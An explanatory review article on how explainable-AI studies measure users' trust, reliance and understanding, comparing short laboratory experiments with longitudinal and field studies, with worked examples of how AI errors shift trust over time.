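# Evaluating AI Explanations over Time and in Real Use, Compared with Single-Session Laboratory Studies

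## What is measured when people use explained AI, and why time and setting matter

Explainable AI (XAI) research aims to give people explanations of why an AI system produced a particular output or how the system works in general. Demand for this research grew as machine-learning models spread into medical diagnosis, lending and hiring, because most people who use modern models can't make sense of their inner workings. Researchers hope that users who see some of the reasons behind a system's advice will follow good advice and catch bad advice. They test this by showing people explanations and measuring what happens, mostly in one short session. The measure, the setting and the length of observation all affect what such a test can show.

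An explanation can be a simple list. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give the example of software that predicts a patient has flu and shows the doctor the symptoms that counted most, with sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The list is produced by LIME, a method that works with any classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, each with some items removed, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most influence to the copies that resemble the original, and the doctor sees the weights. These weights describe how the model behaves for cases like this patient's, so a symptom that barely matters here may matter a great deal for someone else.

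A common way to explain an image model's answer is a heatmap, which colours the regions that pushed the model towards that answer. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced one such method, describes a classifier that sorts photographs into doctors and nurses. Its heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The training pictures came from an image search in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the model had learned the stereotype.

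Other systems show users similar past cases. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making* (2019) addresses software that retrieves similar tissue images from past patients when a pathologist has a new biopsy. The pathologist still has to judge whether the resemblance matters, since an algorithm can rate two samples as similar when they differ in the one respect that decides the diagnosis.

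### Trust, reliance and understanding

Trust is a user's attitude towards a system. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) use a definition from the automation researchers John Lee and Katrina See, in which a person trusts a system when they expect it to help them reach their goals even though the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so researchers measure trust with questionnaires. One well-known scale has twelve items, and the researcher averages a person's ratings into a single score. This score describes the user's attitude. Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves to be trusted, and Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that people often trust systems that are not trustworthy.

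Reliance is what the user does with the advice. When the advice is a choice, such as "approve" or "reject", researchers count how often the user follows it. Adherence, a common measure in workplaces, is the share of recommendations that users accept unchanged. When the advice is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far the user moves towards the advice as a fraction of the gap between it and their first estimate. Someone who values a house at 200,000, sees an AI estimate of 300,000 and settles on 250,000 has moved halfway, which is a weight of 0.5.

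Scharowski and colleagues argue that trust and reliance are only loosely connected, because workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect whether people follow advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants' ratings of their own reliance correlated with their actual agreement with the AI at r = .425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for a record of decisions. However, the record does not show why people accepted a recommendation. A clerk may accept one out of trust or because the working day is nearly over.

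A mental model is a user's understanding of how a system works, which the user relies on to predict what it will do. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) list eleven ways to find out what a user's mental model is. For instance, users can think aloud while they work, draw a diagram of the system, or look for mistakes in a description of it. Hoffman and colleagues advise using more than one method, because a person who draws a good diagram may still predict the system's behavior badly.

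Objective understanding is the accuracy of that mental model, which researchers measure by comparing it with the real system. A prominent test is forward simulation, in which the user sees an input and predicts the system's output, whether or not that output is correct. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers, describes several other tests. Users may have to say which features the system uses, change an input until the decision flips, or predict where the system will fail. The failure test probably bears most directly on reliance, since a user who can predict failures knows when to ignore the system's advice.

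Subjective understanding is how well users believe they understand the system. Researchers can measure it just by asking users to rate a statement such as "I understand this decision algorithm". Rong and colleagues caution that subjective and objective understanding often disagree, so a study that collects only ratings cannot rule out that an explanation left people confident but mistaken.

### Evaluation with and without people

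Many evaluations of explanations involve no users; Rong and colleagues cite a count in which only about a fifth did. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by who takes part and what the task is.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. The researcher chooses a formal stand-in for a good explanation, such as how few features a model uses, and computes it. This costs little and suits methods that are not yet mature, but it assumes that earlier studies with people have shown that the stand-in tracks what people can understand. Human-grounded evaluation tests people on a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Lay participants might pick the better of two explanations, or try to predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation). In application-grounded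 evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the system, or students take a test after using a homework-hint system. Doshi-Velez and Kim count success here as strong evidence, and they propose a demanding baseline based on how much explanations written by humans help other people with the same task.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme does not take into account how long an evaluation lasts. The time they discuss is how long a user can spend on an explanation, which may be very short at a bedside and hours in a research laboratory. An application-grounded evaluation can be over in twenty minutes, and they suggest giving experts a partial task to keep the session short.

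### Duration and realism

A study's length is separate from how realistic its setting is, but the usual contrast between "the lab" and "the real world" combines the two.

In a single-session study, each participant takes part in one sitting. If researchers measure trust or reliance repeatedly over a series of tasks in that sitting, the study is a repeated-trial experiment, which can track changes over an hour but not over a month. A longitudinal study measures the same people, or the same workplace, at several points over days, weeks or years, and risks losing participants along the way (attrition). The word "field" refers to the setting. In a field study, people use a system in their own work or daily life, for any length of time. It becomes a field experiment when the researchers or the organisation vary what users get and compare the results.

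A study can also be realistic in some respects and not in others. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers, of which 20 used novices as participants and seven used a simulated AI. A simulation lets researchers decide when the system errs but, as Visser and colleagues note, it cannot show how any actual explanation method performs.

The online experiment is the familiar short and artificial design. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-analyses one in which crowd workers took advice from an AI about as accurate as they were, with either no explanation or one of three kinds of explanation. A study in which doctors diagnosed their own patients for a single afternoon, using AI advice with explanations, would be short and real. A study that paid the same crowd workers to judge invented loan applications every Monday for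 five weeks would be long and artificial. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) cites a long and real case. Kahng and colleagues developed a tool for visualising activity inside neural networks during a long-term collaboration with machine-learning engineers, then interviewed three engineers and data scientists who had used it.

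Separating the effects of time and setting matters most when results disagree. If explanations helped crowd workers in an hour but did nothing for bank staff over a year, the difference could be because the bank staff know the work better, have more at stake, or have had longer to get used to the system. To isolate the effect of time, a researcher has to keep the setting constant and compare the same staff at different points, such as week one and month six.

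### A worked example: less agreement, better use

Over-reliance means following incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Users who do neither show appropriate reliance.

If an AI system is right in 80 of 100 cases, a user might follow 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones in week one, then 74 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones in week five. Over-reliance, the share of wrong answers that the user follows, has fallen from 70% to 30%, while the user rejects two more right answers. Agreement, the share of all advice that the user follows, has also fallen, from 90% to 80%, so a manager who watched only agreement might think the staff were losing faith in the product.

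| | Week one | Week five | Week five, had the user grown warier of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 76 | 74 | 68 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Agreement | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 7.5% | 15% |
| Cases of appropriate reliance (of 100) | 82 | 88 | 76 |

In week one the user handles 82 cases appropriately, hardly more than the 80 they would get by accepting every answer. By week five they handle 88. They might well score lower on a trust questionnaire in week five, even though they are using the system better, because they now know that it makes mistakes.

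Lower agreement with the AI need not mean that the user relies on it more appropriately. The last column of the table shows a week five in which the user has only become more sceptical and rejects about one in nine of the answers accepted earlier, right and wrong alike. Agreement again ends at 80%, but the user now does worse than at the start. Visser and colleagues state that lower trust on its own makes over-reliance less likely but also reduces correct reliance. Users benefit from being able to tell when not to rely on the AI.

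Even an overall score for appropriate reliance can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants corrected it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper therefore warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

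Agreement with the AI can also be coincidence, because people may hold the same view before they see its output (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). Many experiments therefore ask for the user's own answer first, then show the advice and allow a change. Suppose the task has two options, and in week one the user's first answers are right in 60 of the 80 cases where the AI is right and in 12 of the 20 where it is wrong. Suppose also that the user never abandons an answer the AI confirms. The user then corrected 16 of 20 initial mistakes after seeing right advice, and abandoned 6 of 12 right answers after seeing wrong advice. In the other 8 cases where the user seemed to follow wrong advice, the user had already chosen that answer before seeing it.

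*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both quantities. Relative AI reliance is the share of the user's wrong answers that the user corrected after receiving correct advice, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct answers that the user kept after receiving wrong advice, here 6 of 12, or 50%.

Measuring whether people rely on AI appropriately requires knowing which advice was wrong. In an experiment, researchers know this because they chose the cases. In a hospital or a bank, the correct answer may emerge months later or not at all, and asking staff to record their own answer before they see the software's changes the work being studied. Measures of reliance therefore tend to be crudest in the most realistic settings.

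### Why use should change over time

Visser and colleagues observe that users' mental models and trust keep shifting with familiarity, even when nobody updates the model. How fast this happens depends on the feedback users get about outcomes. Someone who uses predictions of bus arrival times finds out within minutes whether they were right, while a loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower defaults. Participants who never hear the result learn little from extra weeks in a study.

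Users also see the AI make errors, though with a good system this takes time. If an AI is wrong once in 50 cases on average, a participant who works through 50 cases has about a 36% chance of seeing no error. Hoffman and colleagues describe a possible scenario in which a cautious user trusts the system more after a good explanation, then sees it make a mistake no human would make and starts to distrust everything it produces. Further explanations and use may bring the user back to a sensible level of trust between these extremes. A single questionnaire at the end of a session measures trust at only one point in this process. Hoffman and colleagues found that none of the trust scales they reviewed treats trust as a process, and they recommend measuring it repeatedly during use.

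Finally, people may use or rate a system differently because it is new, a novelty effect that fades with exposure. Hoffman and colleagues tie the search for explanations to curiosity, which is triggered by novelty and surprise. People may therefore open fewer explanations as a system becomes familiar, even if the explanations remain just as good.

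## Single-session laboratory studies and the scarcity of anything longer

Most experiments on AI explanations follow a similar procedure, which a participant usually finishes in under an hour. This procedure is good for testing whether an explanation changes what people do with the next piece of advice. Because longer studies are rare, researchers also have to rely on it to study how explanations affect people who use the same system every working day.

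### The standard study

Researchers usually recruit participants through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, where people do small paid jobs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, recruited 260 American adults on Mechanical Turk to test designs meant to keep people from quickly accepting AI advice. Participants chose which ingredient on a plate of food to replace. Participation took 15 minutes on average and paid $2.50, and each person could take part only once. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, paid participants $4 for 20 minutes. They accepted only native English speakers in the United States with an approval rating of at least 95% for earlier work on Prolific.

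Participants then read about the task and the AI, often practise on a few examples, and answer questions that check their understanding. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), an experiment with tasks such as finding grammar errors and planning trips, kept 240 of 293 submissions. It excluded 18 people who failed the comprehension questions and 35 who broke the rules, for example by trying to access the stored solutions.

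Next, the software randomly assigns each person to a version of the system. One group might see the AI's advice alone while another sees the same advice with an explanation. Some researchers add a group that gets random explanations, because people may respond to the mere presence of a justification. In just over 55% of the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed, each participant saw only one version. In about 30%, every participant used all the versions. This second design needs fewer people, but practice with one version can affect how they handle the next, so researchers vary the order.

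The main part of the session is a series of cases, from two to a few dozen. In 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The average study had about 309 participants. At the end, participants may fill in a questionnaire about how much they trusted the AI, how confident they were in their decisions and how demanding they found the work. The researchers then pay them and usually don't follow up.

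### Strengths of the design

The main reason to run a study in a laboratory is that researchers can randomly assign who sees explanations. The groups then differ only by chance in skill, patience and attitude to AI, so a difference in over-reliance that is too large to be due to chance must come from the explanations. In a company where staff choose whether to open an explanation, those who open them may already be more careful than those who don't.

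Researchers can weaken this protection by dropping participants afterwards. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos removed 49 of their 260 participants who, in more than 55% of their answers, had proposed replacing an ingredient that was not on the plate. Removing people who are not trying makes sense, but if a tedious interface makes more people stop trying, the remaining groups are no longer comparable.

Another strength of laboratory studies is that researchers know the right answers and can control the AI's errors. With a simulated AI, they can give one group a system that is right 70% of the time and another group one that is right 90% of the time, and keep everything else identical. Doing this with a working diagnostic system would harm patients. Varying accuracy was the most common way of manipulating the model in the trust experiments that Visser and colleagues surveyed.

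Short studies are also easy to repeat, since another team needs little more than the web pages and the cases. Many researchers now preregister their studies, publishing their hypotheses, measures, exclusion rules and planned number of participants before they collect data. This makes it harder to report only the favorable results later.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes a preregistered experiment on advice from language models, in which 400 Prolific workers each answered two questions. They were split between a control group and three groups that saw different designs meant to improve reliance, such as a disclaimer. Groups of about 100 people can reveal only fairly large effects. Suppose two groups of 100 each answer one question on which the advice is wrong, and about half of each group follows it. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is then about 14 percentage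 points either way. With 400 people in each group, it falls to about 7 points. At the $4 per participant that Vasconcelos and colleagues paid, the 600 extra people in these two groups would cost $2,400 before platform fees.

### How few studies last longer

Much research on explanations does not test them with people, even in a single session. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) states its main finding in its title. That figure is far below the one-fifth that Rong and colleagues cite, but the one-fifth is a share of projects that evaluated explanations in some way, while the lower figure is a share of the whole XAI literature.

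Reviews of studies with human participants often leave out how long those studies lasted. Rong and colleagues reviewed 97 papers, and Visser and colleagues reviewed trust experiments, but neither group reports in the main text how many studies were longitudinal or took place in deployment. Rong and colleagues note that the difference between seeing an explanation once and seeing explanations repeatedly still needs thorough investigation. Visser and colleagues observe that many studies treat trust as a fixed property.

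A more recent review, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), covers 121 user studies from 100 papers on systems such as search engines and recommenders. Of the 46 studies that were purely quantitative experiments, researchers ran 22 on crowdsourcing platforms and only one in the field, where people used the system in their daily lives for four days. These counts exclude the other 75 studies, which were surveys, interviews, workshops and mixed designs.

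The figures for medicine are similar. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI advice, published between June 2013 and May 2025. Twenty-six were surveys, 17 took place in simulated laboratory settings and two in real clinical environments. Twelve of the 45 used a simulated AI. Only one tracked change over time. In that study, clinicians followed clinical guidelines more and more closely during two weeks of AI support. None of the studies gave clinicians feedback on their performance.

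The figure of one in 45 may understate the share of longer studies. Jackson and colleagues excluded any study with fewer than 30 decision-makers, and they rejected 222 papers for this reason after reading them in full. A study that follows the staff of one clinic for a year could easily fall below that minimum.

A study can use a real AI model without examining real use. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) started from 274 papers on healthcare applications and kept 82 user studies, all with a trained model and suitable participants. They excluded, among others, 84 papers with no user study, 19 that used a simulated AI and 18 that tested people without the relevant knowledge, such as participants with no medical background in a study of breast cancer prediction. Even after these exclusions, they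 describe the practical value of explanation methods as insufficiently validated in real-world settings. Raees and Papangelis, who last searched the literature in December 2025, likewise call the development of reliance over time under-explored.

Research on chatbots shows that experiments lasting several weeks are feasible, but few researchers have used them to test explanations. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes randomised trials in which people used chatbots for three, four or twelve weeks. These trials measured outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy and psychological dependence.

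### What twenty cases leave out

Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets 20 cases in a row right is 0.95 to the power 20, or about 36%, so in a study with 20 cases, more than a third of the participants would never see a mistake. Researchers could not measure over-reliance in these participants, because none of them would have received wrong advice.

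| AI's error rate | Average number of errors in 20 cases | Participants who see no error | Participants who see three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 82% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 1 | 36% | 8% |
| 10% | 2 | 12% | 32% |
| 20% | 4 | 1% | 79% |
| 30% | 6 | 0.1% | 96% |

A user probably needs to see several errors to work out when the system fails. If each participant makes 20 decisions and the system has a 5% error rate, only about one participant in 13 would see three or more errors. With 100 participants, the researcher would also have only about 100 decisions involving wrong advice, out of 2,000.

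Researchers therefore plant errors. If they make the AI wrong in six of the 20 cases, every participant sees six errors and the study yields 600 decisions made with wrong advice. But participants are then using an AI with an error rate that few hospitals or banks would accept.

A high error rate also makes explanations more worth reading. If an explanation takes 15 seconds to read and the reader always notices when the advice is wrong, the reader catches one error for every 50 seconds of reading at an error rate of 30%, but only one every five minutes at 5%. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people weigh mental effort against what they expect to gain from it. Participants who read every explanation in an experiment might therefore have good reason to skip most of them at work, even if they understood them perfectly.

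A study lasting several days could use a realistic error rate. A participant who handled 20 cases a day with the 5% system would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error within three days. To have the same chance in a single session, they would have to work through all 60 cases, and by the end tiredness may affect their answers as much as experience does.

Mitchell and colleagues define longitudinal effects as those that grow stronger with longer interaction or appear only after it. They mention satellite navigation, which can erode people's ability to find their way without it. A study lasting one afternoon would be unlikely to reveal that loss, even if participants drove many routes.

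### Can an hour support claims about months?

De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, is mainly concerned with features that make people think before they accept AI advice. One example is cognitive forcing, which can mean withholding the AI's suggestion until the user has considered the case. Such features have reduced over-reliance in experiments. But the experimenters measured accuracy, reliance and trust immediately after people had used the feature, so de Jong argues that their conclusions apply only to that session.

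The benefit could disappear at work in several ways. Users who meet the same prompt every day may learn to answer it without thinking, much as people dismiss familiar security warnings. Experimenters can allow participants extra time, but managers who judge staff by speed may have little patience with a tool that slows work down, especially if a competitor sells the same AI without the delay.

De Jong also worries about loss of skill. A clinician who reviews AI-suggested diagnoses may decide well in every session and still get less practice in reaching a diagnosis alone. The reflective prompts could add to the problem if people come to reflect only when the software tells them to. Measures of reliance would miss this decline, because a doctor could follow good advice and reject bad advice for a year without ever showing how they would manage if the system went down.

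The paper credits several studies of repeated use, including studies of legal decisions, chess and logistics planning. De Jong objects that they track whether people rely on the AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason independently. This objection is too broad, because de Jong also reports that the chess study found players improved or stagnated depending on how they used AI feedback. A fairer objection is that few researchers have measured unaided skill over time.

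De Jong is right that a measurement taken minutes after exposure cannot show whether an effect will last or fade. Most of the reasons to expect fading are plausible but still need testing in this setting. De Jong accepts that this leaves a practical problem, and asks how much evidence would justify introducing a reflective feature and how much would justify rejecting it. A hospital that already uses AI advice has to choose some interface while it waits for a longer study.

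### The case for short studies

Long studies are poor at isolating causes. Over a year in a hospital, developers update the software, experienced staff leave and the mix of patients changes with the seasons. If reliance on the AI falls, any of these could be responsible. Jackson and colleagues recommend longitudinal research but consider controlled designs reasonable, and perhaps preferable, for studying how particular factors affect decisions.

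Thirteen of the studies in their review also tested whether explanations improved the performance of clinicians who used AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse. Longer studies alone would not resolve this disagreement. Only one of the 45 studies followed people over time, so differences in length of use are unlikely to account for it. Differences in the tasks, the explanations and the clinicians are more plausible causes, and short experiments can vary each of them separately.

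Many faults in explanations show up within the first hour. Rong and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw explanations were less able to identify the model's incorrect predictions. Jackson and colleagues found three studies in which explanations made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice. Rong and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their understanding of a model lower after being asked to apply that understanding. A developer who gets a result like this can redesign the explanation before it reaches a clinic.

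Some short studies have exposed weaknesses in how short studies are usually run. According to Rong and colleagues, an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues compared a task in which people predicted what the AI would do with one in which they made decisions with its help. Results on the first task did not reliably predict results on the second, and people trusted different explanations in each. Colley and colleagues found that explanations raised trust in a simulated self-driving car but not when people watched footage of real roads. Both problems concern how realistic the task is, and researchers can fix them without making the study longer.

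A bad result in a single session is a good reason to re-examine an explanation, but not always to abandon it. Crowd workers paid $2.50 may ignore an explanation that a doctor would study closely. Other explanations may only help after practice. A heatmap could fail a 20-minute experiment because radiologists seeing it for the first time misread it and follow wrong advice, even if they would learn over several hundred scans which patterns tend to accompany the model's mistakes.

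## Experiments with errors inside one sitting: how trust falls and recovers

A radiologist may need several hundred scans to learn how an AI system fails, but trust starts to change within minutes. Repeated-trial experiments can track these changes from case to case. A common design is to let participants get used to accurate advice, introduce one or more errors, and then observe how they respond to later accurate advice.

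*Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used this plan in a simulated airport security check. The analysis covered 280 US residents, who each checked X-ray images of 39 bags for six kinds of banned object and took about 29 minutes on average. The AI was right about the first 12 bags, wrong about the next three and right about the last 24. For each bag, participants saw the AI's verdict, said whether they agreed, and could then open the bag to learn the truth, which meant a ten-second wait. Participants who didn't open a bag never learned whether the AI was right about it, so the researchers chose errors that an amateur could spot with a little effort.

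Agreement with the AI fell sharply during the three errors. In the groups that saw either no explanations or an explanation with every bag, the odds of agreeing (agreements per disagreement) were about 73 times as high in the first phase as during the errors, and about 87 times as high in the last phase.

These figures exaggerate the loss of trust. When the AI warns about a knife in a bag that someone can see is harmless, they should disagree, whatever they think of the AI in general. Lost trust would show up afterwards as reluctance to accept correct answers, and there was little sign of it. Participants who had seen explanations agreed with the AI about as often over the last 24 bags as over the first 12. They could still have been wary for a few bags straight after the errors, since an average over 24 bags might not show this.

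Wang and colleagues also removed one participant who had agreed with all three wrong answers, which they took as a sign of inattention or confusion. One exclusion out of 281 hardly affects the results. But agreeing with all three errors is also the most extreme over-reliance this experiment could have recorded, and a stricter version of the rule would remove the people such studies most need to understand.

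### What one failure costs

To measure how much a single error lowers trust, researchers need a trust rating after every case. In *User Trust Dynamics*, Yu, Conway and colleagues (2017) collected such ratings from 21 people, mostly students, in a 45-minute session. Participants played quality inspectors in a drinking-glass factory. A warning light indicated whether a glass was faulty, they decided whether to pass it or examine it, and then they saw its true condition. They inspected 30 glasses with each of four versions of the system, which were right 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. None of the versions gave explanations.

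Yu and colleagues rescaled each person's ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. On this scale, a single failure lowered trust by 0.17 on average, two in a row by 0.32, and three by 0.58. Five correct answers in a row raised it by only 0.205, hardly more than four did. Yu and colleagues conclude that each further failure lowers trust more than the one before, but their averages show this only for the third, which lowered it by another 0.26, compared with 0.15 for the second. Runs of three failures must also have been rare, and most would have come from the least accurate system.

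Trust in the imperfect systems stabilized after 20 to 26 glasses, at a level that closely followed their accuracy. However, well-calibrated trust did not guarantee good decisions. Participants increasingly overrode the 70% system, although they couldn't see the glass and the light was their only information. If good and faulty glasses were about equally common, they would have done best by following the light every time.

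Failures late in a block of 30 glasses lowered trust less than early ones, an effect Yu and colleagues call the inertia of trust.

### A simple model of trust

A small model shows how the order of successes and failures affects trust. It is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Trust lies between 0 and 1. After a success it moves 10% of the way to 1, and after a failure it loses 30% of its current value. If T is trust before the case, then:

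- after a success, trust becomes T + 0.1 × (1 − T)
- after a failure, trust becomes 0.7 × T

Suppose two users start at 0.5 and both see five right answers and one wrong one. The first sees the error last, and the second sees it first.

| Case | Error last: answer | Error last: trust afterwards | Error first: answer | Error first: trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.55 | wrong | 0.35 |
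| 2 | right | 0.60 | right | 0.42 |
| 3 | right | 0.64 | right | 0.47 |
| 4 | right | 0.67 | right | 0.53 |
| 5 | right | 0.70 | right | 0.57 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.49 | right | 0.62 |
| Average of the six readings | | 0.61 | | 0.49 |

The first user's trust rises to 0.70 over five cases, then falls back to its starting level in one case. It takes six more successes to return to 0.70.

A failure weighs more than a success in this model, so an AI has to be right much more than half the time just to keep the trust it has. At a trust of 0.5, a failure lowers trust by 0.15 and a success raises it by 0.05, so trust holds steady only if three answers in four are right. Yu and colleagues found that trust declined in a system that was 70% accurate but not in one that was 80% accurate, and they suggest that the threshold lies in between. The close match with the model is a coincidence, because other step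 sizes would have put the threshold elsewhere.

### Why a closing questionnaire misleads

The first user in the table trusted the system more than the second in five of the six cases, and also on average (0.61 versus 0.49, bottom row). A researcher who gave them a questionnaire only after the sixth case would conclude the opposite, because the first user's trust was then 0.49 and the second's was 0.62.

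The researcher calculates this average by plotting trust against time and dividing the area under this trust curve by the length of the session. In *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017) found that the average captured a person's trust across their whole experience with a system better than the usual questionnaire after the experiment.

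The closing score, 0.49, is the relevant figure for predicting whether the user will accept the seventh answer, because it describes their trust at that moment. The average is better for comparing two explanation designs over a whole session, because a single badly timed error can't dominate it. But the average doesn't show how trust changed during the session. A user who stays at 0.6 throughout has the same average as one who falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.3, and the second may be about to stop using the system. Neither score measures whether the trust was deserved.

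When the model is applied to the baggage experiment, trust starts at 0.5, rises to 0.86 after twelve successes, falls to 0.29 after three failures, and reaches 0.94 after 24 more successes. Questionnaires given only before and after the task would show a large rise but miss the drop caused by the errors. Wang and colleagues found that participants rated the AI more favourably on most items of their trust questionnaire after the 39 bags than before. This is weak evidence that trust survives errors in general, because participants had just seen 24 correct answers in a row.

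Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016), in *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, argued early against measuring trust with only a single questionnaire at the end. Fifteen students and university staff used software that sorted passages of an interview transcript into categories and learned from their corrections. Some participants saw which words and punctuation had led to each choice, and others saw no explanation. During the task, which took 60 to 90 minutes, participants thought aloud and rated their trust at regular intervals.

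Trust rose towards the middle of the task and then returned to its starting level among people who saw explanations, but fell among those who didn't. Their comments suggest different reasons for these changes. People with explanations talked mainly about how well the software was doing, and lost trust when its choices seemed to get worse. People without explanations complained that they couldn't follow the software, and one said, "I just don't understand why it's making the decisions it's making."

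This evidence is thin. Holliday and colleagues published curves for four participants, two from each group, chosen because their comments were the most illuminating. They describe the four as representative, but the difference in overall trust between the groups was not statistically significant. They argue that a closing questionnaire alone could have led someone to conclude wrongly that explanations had no effect. With 15 people, it is hard to tell whether that conclusion would have been wrong. The study is more useful for showing that two people can report the same low trust for different reasons, one because the software makes mistakes and the other because they don't understand how it works.

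Averaging trust over people can hide as much as averaging it over time. Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Trust Evolution Over Time in Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, grouped 160 Mechanical Turk workers by how their trust changed during the task. The workers had to find 12 true news stories to share, with help from an AI that flagged fakes. The AI made one error after every three correct answers. They estimated its accuracy a third of the way through, two thirds of the way through and at the end. Perceived accuracy is only part of trust, but people can report it as a number.

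The largest group, 36.3%, raised their estimate and then lowered it. Another 23.6% raised it both times, 21.0% lowered it both times, 10.8% never changed it, and 8.3% lowered it and then raised it. These patterns differed between the versions of the AI (p = 0.033). Most people who saw a heatmap over the story's words raised their estimate and then lowered it, while raising it both times was more common among people who saw no explanation or a chart of which articles had counted most.

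Mohseni, Yang and colleagues describe the rise and fall as initial over-trust that users then correct, but three readings per person can't support much interpretation. If someone's three answers varied at random, the middle one would be the highest a third of the time and the lowest a third of the time. Among people who changed their estimate, 41% rose and then fell, which is not far above a third, but only 9% fell and then rose. So the estimates were not pure noise, and the clearest pattern is that few people lost confidence early and regained it later.

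### Early errors, late errors and first impressions

Early failures reduced trust more than late ones in Yu and colleagues' factory task and in *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), which varied the timing of errors. The simple model predicts the opposite, because the user has more trust to lose later on. In the 2024 experiment, 208 people evaluated 14 legal cases, each before and after receiving advice from an algorithm that performed well overall but erred either early or late in the series.

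Trust fell significantly after both early and late errors, then recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and also recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that a good record makes people more tolerant of an occasional mistake. This is plausible, but without a direct comparison, a significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in the other do not show that the two falls differed.

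A small change to the model can account for tolerance. If five successes halve the loss of trust from the next failure, from 30% to 15%, then trust for the first user in the table falls from 0.70 to 0.60 instead of 0.49, and recovers after three successes instead of six. This tolerance may be sensible, because one error after two cases could mean that the system is wrong half the time, while one error after fifty hardly changes the estimated error rate.

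Users' tolerance of errors becomes a problem when the software's good record covers only the easy part of the job. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, tested this with software that searched cooking videos for particular actions and objects. It recognised some things reliably, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples. Participants had to check whether kitchen staff were following nine rules, for example that nobody used pineapple on more than three days a week. Four rules depended on things the software recognised well, four on things it recognised badly, and one was an attention check. Half the participants began with the rules that suited the software and half with the rules that didn't. Within each half, some saw explanations, which showed the relevant video segments, the combinations the software had detected there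 and its confidence in each item.

The 110 students in the analysis took about 20 minutes to check the same nine rules. Those who began with the software's weaknesses made fewer mistakes than those who began with its strengths. The order accounted for about 6% of the variation in errors once the other factors were set aside (partial η² = 0.058). However, students who began with the weaknesses underestimated how well the software recognised the things it was good at, and judged this less accurately than the other group. This effect was of similar size. Nourani and colleagues attribute these differences to anchoring, in which early information has too much influence on later judgements.

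The study describes the strengths-first group as having a better mental model of what the software could do well. These people may instead have thought more highly of the software overall. That would also make their estimates of its strengths more accurate, though it should have made their estimates of its weaknesses less accurate. The study found no significant difference in the estimates of weaknesses, perhaps because many of the weaknesses were hard to notice. When the software failed to find an action, it placed the video in a long list of non-matches that few people would check.

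Explanations neither removed the effect of order nor reduced mistakes. Participants also predicted whether the software would match particular images to a search, and they were right 59.9% of the time with explanations and 60.1% without, compared with 50% for guessing. But participants who saw explanations were significantly more confident in these predictions. They also reached the same standard of work with fewer searches per rule, so the explanations may have saved some effort.

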